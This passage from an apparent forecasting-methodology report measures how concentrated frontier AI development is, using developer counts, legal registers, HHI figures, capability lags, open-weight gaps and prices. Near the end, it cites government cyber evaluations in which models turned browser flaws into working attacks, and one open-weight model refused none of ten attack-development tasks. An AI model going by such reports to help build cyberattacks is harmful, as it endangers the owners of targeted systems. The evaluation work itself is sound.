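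*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm doesn't name the analysts, and the projections count models rather than developers, who can each have several. Even so, a question about whether 20 developers will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 could easily resolve yes on a unipolar trajectory, as long as the trailing developers kept spending.

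A relative threshold rises with the leader's compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the 2023 Metaculus workshop's cut-off of a tenth of the leader's compute corresponds to being 20 months behind the leader, and Arb Research's cut-off of a hundredth to being more than three years behind. The advantage of a relative threshold is that the count of frontier developers falls when one lab gets far ahead of the others. But outsiders have to estimate the leader's compute, and if the leader trained its best model in secret, they would count too many rivals.

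### Counting by capability

According to INET, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 in October 2024. GPT-4 was 19 months old by then, so this is the number of companies that could reach a past frontier. Only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held the top ECI score at any time from March 2023 to June 2026.

A count of record holders leaves out close followers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model's score of 147.10 was within three points of the record, but xAI did not take the lead. A question could instead count every developer whose best model is within a set distance of the record. If that distance is only two or three points, measurement error determines which developers are counted, because Epoch's confidence intervals for the best models are more than ten points wide.

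Ten points would be safer, but the number of months they represent depends on the pace of progress. The record rose from 150 to about 161 between August 2025 and June 2026, so ten points represented about nine months of progress. By November it had reached 174, so ten points represented only about four months, if the scale stayed the same. A lab that consistently trailed by six months would have counted as a frontier developer in June but not in November.

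Defining the distance in time solves this. The rule would count every developer whose best model matches or beats the record as it stood a year earlier. If only one developer qualifies, no rival has reached the leader's level of a year ago, which is how CFG defines a clear front-runner. By this rule, there were at least three frontier developers at the end of June 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all passed the record of June 2025. The figure of 14 companies for October 2024 is roughly comparable, because GPT-4 still held the record a year before.

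| Rule | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the original GPT-4 (INET) | 14 companies | October 2024 |
| At or above the ECI record of a year earlier | At least 3 developers | June 2026 |
| Has held the ECI record | 3 developers | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission) | "A handful" of companies | December 2024 |
| Models trained above 10²⁶ FLOP (Crowell & Moring) | "Only a handful" of models | 2026 |
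| Within a tenth of the compute behind the first transformative AI | 4 actors (median forecast) | When that AI arrives |

### Legal registers

Forecasters would not have to estimate compute if developers had to identify themselves in a register. New York's RAISE Act requires registration from "large frontier developers", which use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to National Law Review's legal guide *New York RAISE Act*. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the office that runs the register to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their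 contact details.

Illinois has the same two thresholds. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency every year from January 2027. New York requires renewal only every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the New York statute. Illinois will have a more useful public record from 2028, when each large frontier developer must begin hiring an independent auditor every year and publishing a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its own website. California has the same thresholds and no register, but large developers there must publish safety frameworks, which researchers could count with some effort.

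In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, and they can argue that the model doesn't deserve the label, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Anyone using that list to count developers would have to group the models by owner.

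| Jurisdiction | Who files | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | A list of developers that have filed |
| Illinois | The same | Redacted audit reports on developers' websites, from 2028 |
| California | No registration | Safety frameworks on developers' websites |
| European Union | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | A list of models, subject to trade secrecy |

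These registers could miss labs that matter for polarity. New York's list would omit a lab with enormous computing power but no sales, unless the lab belonged to a group with enough revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits its definition of a developer to people and nongovernmental organisations, so the leading labs could disappear from the register if a government took them over and ran them itself.

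The list also depends on who complies. New York's specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. A foreign developer might ignore the filing requirement. Because a filing can stand for two years, a company could also stay on the list for some time after it stops training frontier models.

### Calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

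A count of developers gives equal weight to a lab with half the market and a lab with 1% of it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) accounts for size by adding up the squares of the participants' percentage market shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here 3.3.

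US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800, which corresponds to about 5.6 equal-sized firms. From 2010 until 2023 the threshold was 2,500, or four equal-sized firms. A forecasting question should state the threshold as a number, because the agencies could redefine "highly concentrated" while the question is open.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared stages of the AI supply chain by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), calculating some values and taking others directly from published sources. Some stages, such as the market for AI accelerator chips, have no index because the data give only the largest share. The study is a single-author working paper by an economist at the State University of New York, but its data and code are public. One of its results, the HHI by country for frontier models, is easy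 to reproduce. Of the 164 frontier models released in 2025 in Epoch AI's data, Chinese organisations released 79 (48.2%) and American ones 68 (41.5%). The squares of those two percentages add up to about 4,040. The other 17 models add almost nothing if each came from a different country, and 107 points if they all came from the same one. The HHI was therefore between about 4,040 and 4,150, the same concentration as 2.4 or 2.5 countries with equal shares.

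When a source groups small participants together, Akimitsu always makes the assumption that gives the lowest value, so his values are lower bounds. The table converts his main figures into the equivalent number of equal-sized participants.

| Market | Shares of | HHI | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Frontier models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Model developers | Usage on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
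| Cloud providers | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory | Sales, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Countries of model developers | Frontier models released in 2026, to July | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Sales, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The figure of 5,539 needs particular caution because it covers only 23 models. If each model is counted under only one country, the only split that gives this value is 16, 6 and 1. If one of the first country's models had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 5,200. The 2025 data contain seven times as many models, so one model changes the index far less.

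### Why releases, usage and revenue disagree

Model development looks as concentrated as a market of 20 equal developers when measured by releases, and as a market of nine when measured by usage. The release figure counts every model equally, so a company that publishes ten small variants in a year gets ten times the share of a company that publishes one model, even if customers use only the second company's model. The usage figure is better evidence of what customers choose, but it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to models from many companies. It leaves out people who use a developer's own app or buy from the developer directly.

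Whether a question measures concentration by company or by country matters at least as much. On 20 July 2026, no provider had as much as a fifth of usage on OpenRouter, but Chinese developers together had about 66% and American ones about 33%, which gives an HHI of about 5,445 by country. The country figure would be the relevant one for a scenario such as CFG's Arms Race, where governments direct the labs.

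Usage also differs from revenue, because a cheap model can handle many requests and bring in little money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lab has 20% of usage and charges $10 per unit, while eight others have 10% each and charge $1. The HHI is 1,200 by usage but about 5,200 by revenue, because the expensive lab takes in 71% of the revenue. The same market is therefore below the US threshold on one measure and far above it on the other.

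Akimitsu's cloud figure uses revenue, but his figures for model developers don't. Extending his method to the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would mean deciding how to compare revenue that they report differently. A private lab may announce a run rate (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve), which inflates its share if it is growing fast, while a listed company publishes audited annual accounts. An author should use the same twelve months for every company and mark any unaudited figures.

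Google's share needs its own rule, because a company can earn money from a model through search, cloud services and subscriptions without selling the model separately. The New York and Illinois thresholds don't help because they cover the revenue of a developer and all its affiliates, which would include Google's advertising. When a cloud company sells access to another company's model, the customer's payment could appear in both companies' revenue, so the question's author also has to decide which company's share should include it.

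### Whether low concentration will last

Korinek and Jai Vipra see strong pressure towards concentration. There are economies of scale, because training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, while running it for one more customer cost relatively little. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per customer if ten million people use the model and $10 if a hundred million do. There are also economies of scope, since one model can work in many industries. Early leaders have an advantage in obtaining computing power and proprietary data, and in hiring the few researchers who can build such systems.

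INET describes several ways in which the market could then tip towards one or a few companies. Better models attract users, whose data help to improve the models, and people who are used to one system are reluctant to switch. The process most relevant to a unipolar trajectory is what Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab uses its best AI to build the next one faster. This would begin inside the lab, and usage and revenue shares would show it only after the lab had released something its rivals couldn't match.

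Several forces work against concentration. In late 2024, competition kept prices so low that some observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that cheaper inference, smaller models, open weights and rented cloud capacity also make entry easier, though newcomers would still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services.

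The OpenRouter figures show that usage on that platform had not tipped by July 2026, almost two years after Korinek's warning. This is weak evidence against the warning. Customers of a routing service can switch models easily, so the platform probably leaves out many people who would stay with one provider out of habit.

A high HHI doesn't establish that a company has market power, either. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2019 that concentration also rises when efficient firms win customers from weaker ones. Steven Berry and colleagues warned that year against inferring market power directly from concentration figures. Measured concentration also depends on the market's boundaries. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally.

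Akimitsu replies that buyers can't avoid any stage in his supply chain. This is convincing for the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company makes. It is less convincing for AI models, because a customer may be able to replace a leading model with a cheap one for translation but not for difficult programming. If one lab had the only model that could do a valuable task, that lab's share of all usage might still be modest.

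It is unclear how high concentration further up the supply chain affects polarity. TSMC does about 90% of advanced chip packaging, which doesn't put any developer ahead if it serves them all on similar terms. But if a government made it supply only one side, the others could lose access to the best chips, even though the HHI for packaging would stay at 8,100.

Akimitsu's example of such leverage is gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 99% of it, began to require export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price matters little, because if an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price adds only 0.9% to that cost. The danger is losing the supply altogether. Forecasters would therefore learn more about these chokepoints from questions about export bans than from questions about the HHI.

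### Mergers, exits and shared owners

When two companies merge, a count of companies falls by one, and the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of usage in July 2026 and no other had as much as 16%, so a merger of the two largest would have added at most about 608 points. The index would then have been roughly 1,757, still below 1,800, although one company would have had about a third of all usage.

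When a company exits, the change in HHI depends on where its customers go. If they spread across the remaining companies in proportion to size, the new HHI is (HHI − x²) / (1 − x)², where x is the departing company's share and both x and the HHI are written as fractions. The exit of a provider with 10% of usage would then raise the HHI from 1,149 to about 1,295. The rise would be larger if most of its customers chose the market leader.

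Open-weight models complicate exits, because people can keep using them after the developer closes. Their usage should stay in the market total, but the closed developer should not count as a competitor. Under the rule based on the year-old ECI record, a lab that stops training drops out once that record exceeds its best model's score.

Cross-shareholdings are harder because a shareholder can have influence without control. INET points to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic. Marciniak notes that the same large companies can be suppliers, investors and competitors of one developer. The Illinois law suggests a reasonable cut-off. It treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, and these companies should count as one.

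When one company owns a minority stake in another, a question's author can calculate the HHI twice, once with the companies separate and once with them combined. For example, hypothetical market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% give an HHI of 2,250. If the company with 15% owns a large minority stake in the company with 30%, combining them gives 3,150. The real concentration lies between the two figures, so if the question resolves the same way on both, forecasters don't need to agree on how much influence the stake confers.

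New York's filings could supply some of the ownership data. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the requirement covers only owners of at least 50%. A lab that listed its shares would therefore no longer have to name its minority investors in the filing, even if they kept their stakes. The statute requires the state to publish the list of filers but doesn't specify whether the list will include ownership details.

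### A question about the number of developers

New York's register has no past values, and its fixed compute threshold would raise the number of developers it lists in most scenarios. The question below uses the year-old ECI record instead.

> On 31 December 2027, how many developers will have released a model that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the best model released by 31 December 2026? The possible answers are one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. All scores are the point estimates in Epoch AI's public table as of 31 January 2028. If Epoch has replaced the ECI with an index it describes as the successor, that index applies. Two developers count as one if, on 31 December 2027, one controls the other or the same owner controls both. A minority stake does not combine them. A developer that has closed without a buyer does not count. If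 Epoch names several developers for a model, only the first counts. If Epoch has not updated the table since 30 June 2027, the question is void. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

The ranges are based on the earlier readings of about 14 in October 2024, which used other benchmarks, and at least three in June 2026. An answer of one has its own range because it would mean the leader was a clear front-runner by CFG's definition. Like the question about the longest lead, this one covers only released models.

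### A question about the HHI

The index for usage on OpenRouter would be an obvious subject for a forecasting question, but a single reading of 1,149 isn't enough to tell how much it varies from month to month. The index would pass 1,800 if the largest provider grew from 19% to about 36% of usage and the others shrank in proportion. An author could collect readings for a few months before deciding whether 1,800 is a reasonable threshold. The index for releases by country has a longer record.

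> Will the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of frontier models released in 2027, by country of developer, be above 5,000? On 31 December 2026, the question's author saves the code of the AI Stack Concentration Dashboard, the public companion to Akimitsu's 2026 paper. To resolve the question, its author runs the saved code on Epoch AI's data as of 30 June 2028. Each model counts toward the country listed for its developer in the data, even if the developer later moves or changes owner. If Epoch's data are no longer available, the question resolves on the dashboard's latest figure for 2027, or is void if there is none. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

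An HHI above 5,000 proves that one country released more than half of the models, because the index can't be higher than the largest percentage share multiplied by 100. With 5,000 as the threshold, the answer would have been no in 2023, when the index was about 2,977, and in 2025, when it was between 4,040 and 4,150. The partial figure for 2026 would have given a yes, but it would have turned to no if two of the 23 models had come from the second country instead of the first. The six-month wait gives Epoch time to add models it missed at first.

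The answer would show how model releases were shifting between countries, but not how good the models were. Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American ones in 2025, yet no Chinese developer led the ECI on any day that year.

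## Data on capability and price gaps between leaders and followers

A count of developers doesn't show how far the followers are behind the leader. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) with 159.35, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60. A forecaster could describe the gap as about eight points, as roughly half a year, or by the share of tasks that only the leading model could do. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a question has to specify one.

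### Points, months and tasks

A gap in points is the difference between two scores on the same day. Dividing it by the pace of progress gives a gap in months. By Epoch's estimates, the record has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a gap of eight points equals six to seven months.

The pace varies, however. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. At the apparent pace of June to November 2026, a gain of eight points took only about three months.

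Converting points into a share of tasks requires a model of how ability affects success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies by ten the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

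| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 38 percentage points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 percentage points |
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 percentage points |

The same difference in ability produces a large gap in scores on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44% on PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language, but both scored 96% on a set of school mathematics competition problems. A tester could therefore make the gap look small by choosing easy problems, so it is reassuring that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance.

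An overall score can also hide tasks that a follower cannot do at all. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced no such attacks but still scored 32% overall, because the benchmark also gives credit for earlier steps in an attack.

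A constant gap in months can become a growing gap in usefulness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months and a follower is always seven months behind. When the leader's horizon is two hours, the follower's is one. After six more doublings, the leader's is 128 hours and the follower's is 64, so the difference has grown from one hour to 64. A customer with a 100-hour project would then prefer the leader, but one with one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference.

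### The distance between the top developers

Epoch's May 2026 table gives these scores for the best models of seven developers. The last column assumes progress of 14.5 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
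| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.16 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 9.4 | 7.8 |

The four American developers were within about four points of one another, with overlapping confidence intervals. The Chinese developers scored lower but were close to each other. On this evidence, the top of the field was multipolar among companies and less so among countries, as in CFG's Big AI scenario.

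When models are this close in capability, rank is a poor measure of the gap between them. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because four American companies had released newer models.

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June, the gap was nine points, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 51. The gap appears to have doubled, but between the two dates Artificial Analysis changed its method and added benchmarks on which Chinese models did worse. The best Chinese score fell from 51 to 47, which would be odd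 if the scale had stayed the same.

### The open-weight lag

Epoch measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each day, it finds the best open-weight model so far and the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the index many times. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beats the older closed leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

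In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. From January to May 2026, it averaged four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers only five months.

Four months also seems short for eight points, which would take more than six months on the long-run trend. Most of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule, which lets an open-weight model count as equal to a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. A question about "the open-weight lag" could therefore resolve differently depending on which rule its author had in mind.

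Points from the two editions aren't interchangeable either. In 2025, Epoch compared the seven-point gap to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 table.

### One model, five lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several testers estimated how far it was behind the closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of cyber test for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack without help. The largest example was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

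CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the analyst yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index to look for the first closed model that reached an open model's score.

| Tester | Measure | Closed models GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
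| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Combined cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would have put it no more than two months behind. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored far below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that Z.ai could not have trained on.

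Private tests often show larger gaps than public ones. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied two. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found similar trends on public and private benchmarks but estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose versions may work less well than the originals. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

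AISI reported a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro together, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range may understate DeepSeek's lag, because V4 Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at cyber tasks.

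The latest estimates show no further narrowing. Epoch AI's dated list, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September.

### The gap between the United States and China

In May 2026, the open-weight gap and the gap between the two countries were the same, because Kimi K2.6 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model on the ECI. The gaps would differ if an American company released a leading open-weight model, or if a Chinese company kept its best model closed. A question should therefore specify which two groups it compares.

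Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States differ widely. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's introduction to a Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Korea Times cites reports, including one from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, suggesting that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, projects that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American labs have made their models harder to copy.

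The most striking sign of convergence comes from LiveBench, a set of benchmarks. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May, and 3% (81.1 against 83.4) after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Over the same period, estimates of the time lag mostly stayed between four and seven months.

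The best unit for measuring a gap depends on the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead, so months are the natural unit for decisions about slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For a year, evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind, yet many people still described China as catching up or winning. Writing a forecasting question requires choosing a threshold before the data arrive, though it can't establish how large a lead should be.

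### Bounded and unbounded measures

LiveBench scores can't exceed 100, so the gap between leaders and followers shrinks as both approach that limit. The gap looks larger when measured by errors. If the scores are read as percentages, the American model failed on 16.6% of the test and the Chinese model failed on 18.9%, about 14% more.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when such gaps close. They compare a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If t is the number of years since they had the same effective compute, C₀, their compute is

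Fixed budget: (g_h × g_a)^t × C₀

Frontier: (g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀

The paper estimates that hardware efficiency grows 1.36-fold a year (g_h), that better algorithms and data contribute 2.8-fold growth (g_a), and that the frontier developer's investment grows 3.0-fold (g_i). The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year and the frontier developer's 11.4-fold.

Whether the performance gap closes depends on the measure. If the measure has a ceiling, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the ceiling. If it has no ceiling, and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A measure that rises with the logarithm of compute grows too fast for the gap to close. The gap after t years is t × log(g_i), so it widens by the same amount every year. Fogelson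 and colleagues cite evidence that a general capability index built like the ECI behaves this way.

The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizons. The table uses the paper's settings, in which time horizons double every seven months and both developers start at GPT-4's level.

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget success |
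|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

Between the fourth and eighth years, the same trend shrinks the gap on one-hour tasks from 33 percentage points to about 7 and widens the gap in time horizons from 10 hours to more than 1,300. The gap on one-hour tasks also widens before it narrows, so a bounded measure can make the field look unipolar for years before the gap starts to shrink. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised estimates, not forecasts. Progress has already been faster than they assume. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

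In this model, the fixed-budget developer is 11 months behind after two years and 22 months behind after four. The measured open-weight lag hasn't grown like this, partly because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, released in December 2024, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro, released 16 months later. Its training compute therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year, faster than a fixed budget allows in the model but slower than the 4.1-fold growth at the frontier. Followers may also learn from the leaders' published models, an effect the paper's equations leave out.

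The right measure depends on what people value. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so the gap between chess programs has closed for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but two companies whose programs play each other would still care which is stronger. Similarly, many developers may eventually have models that can automate a phishing campaign, while an advantage in attacking well-defended networks could last much longer. Fogelson and colleagues expect concentration in some areas and diffusion in others.

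They also identify cases their framework doesn't cover well. If a contract goes to whoever has the best model, a tiny advantage wins the whole contract, even on a measure with a ceiling. Leaders might also keep their algorithmic advances secret, which would slow followers down.

### Prices of leading and following models

Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, with separate prices for input and output. They charge much less for input that the model has recently processed, because they can store the results. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, using the prices below.

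| Price per million tokens, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

List prices alone don't determine which model is cheaper, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. On problems that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

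AISI compared the open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well. A 100-million-token attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The Center for a New American Security's report found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on the platform OpenRouter. These ratios vary so much that anyone writing a question about the price premium has to specify the models and tasks.

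AISI's figures also suggest that DeepSeek had cut its prices, since 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45 at the spring rates, even if every token had been stored input. A fixed level of ability tends to get cheaper for other reasons too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that effective training compute per dollar is multiplied by about 3.8 each year. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched what frontier models could do a year or less earlier. A follower's low price is therefore normal, and a leader would need to keep improving to go on charging more.

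### What a lasting premium would show

A leader that charges several times as much as its rivals for years might have market power, the ability to hold prices well above costs without losing many customers. The premium would be stronger evidence of market power if customers paid it even for tasks that a cheaper model did equally well, because they would then be paying extra for something other than better results.

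But a premium has other possible causes. A company may prefer a supplier that its lawyers trust, or pay for reliability on occasional hard tasks. A larger model may cost more to run. A closed developer also has to recover its training costs. Anyone can host an open-weight model without having paid to train it, so competition between hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running it.

A large price gap can come from an unusually low follower price. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that China's AI industry, with more than 1,100 language models and a price war, may stay unprofitable until 2030. As an invented example, suppose a leader's model costs $6 to run and sells for $10, while a follower's costs $3 and sells for $2. The leader charges five times as much as the follower, but only 67% more than its own running cost. If the follower raised its price to $4, the ratio between the two prices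 would halve without any change in the leader's market power.

Cost data would show whether a price gap reflects market power or a difference in costs, but labs seldom publish costs for individual models. Economists have the same difficulty in other industries. One study estimated that average American markups rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%, as Akimitsu recounts, but the economist Chad Syverson has warned that estimates based on company accounts depend on strong assumptions. A price ratio can therefore indicate what customers will pay for a lead, but it is weak evidence of market power until someone accounts for the difference in costs.

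### Unreleased models

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. GPT-6.2 Astra was in Epoch's index by November, but its score doesn't show when OpenAI first had a model that capable.

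If both the leader and the follower wait before releasing their models, the lag between the finished models is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose an open-weight model is released four months after the closed model it matches. If the leader held its model back for five months, as the lab does in CFG's Take-off scenario, and the follower held its own back for one month, the true lag is eight months. If both waited equally long, the true lag is the four months between the releases.

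A leader that starts withholding its best models would therefore appear to lose ground while its real lead grew. Delaying release can also lengthen that lead. On 8 September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. If the accusation is right, withholding a model could slow followers, because they can't distill a model that nobody outside the lab can query.

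Published results give forecasters partial evidence about unreleased models. The mathematics manuscripts show that OpenAI's model existed by October 2026, so if the company released it in March 2027, the delay would be at least five months. The manuscripts don't provide a score for comparing the model with its rivals, because no outsider has tested rival models on the same work with the same effort.

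CAISI evaluated closed models with some safeguards switched off to test their full ability. This can make the measured capability gap larger than the one customers experience, because the public versions may block requests about cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-development tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. A weaker model that complies may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

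### A question about the lag

The question below uses the stricter version of Epoch's rule, because the 5% version requires resampled data that a resolver might not have.

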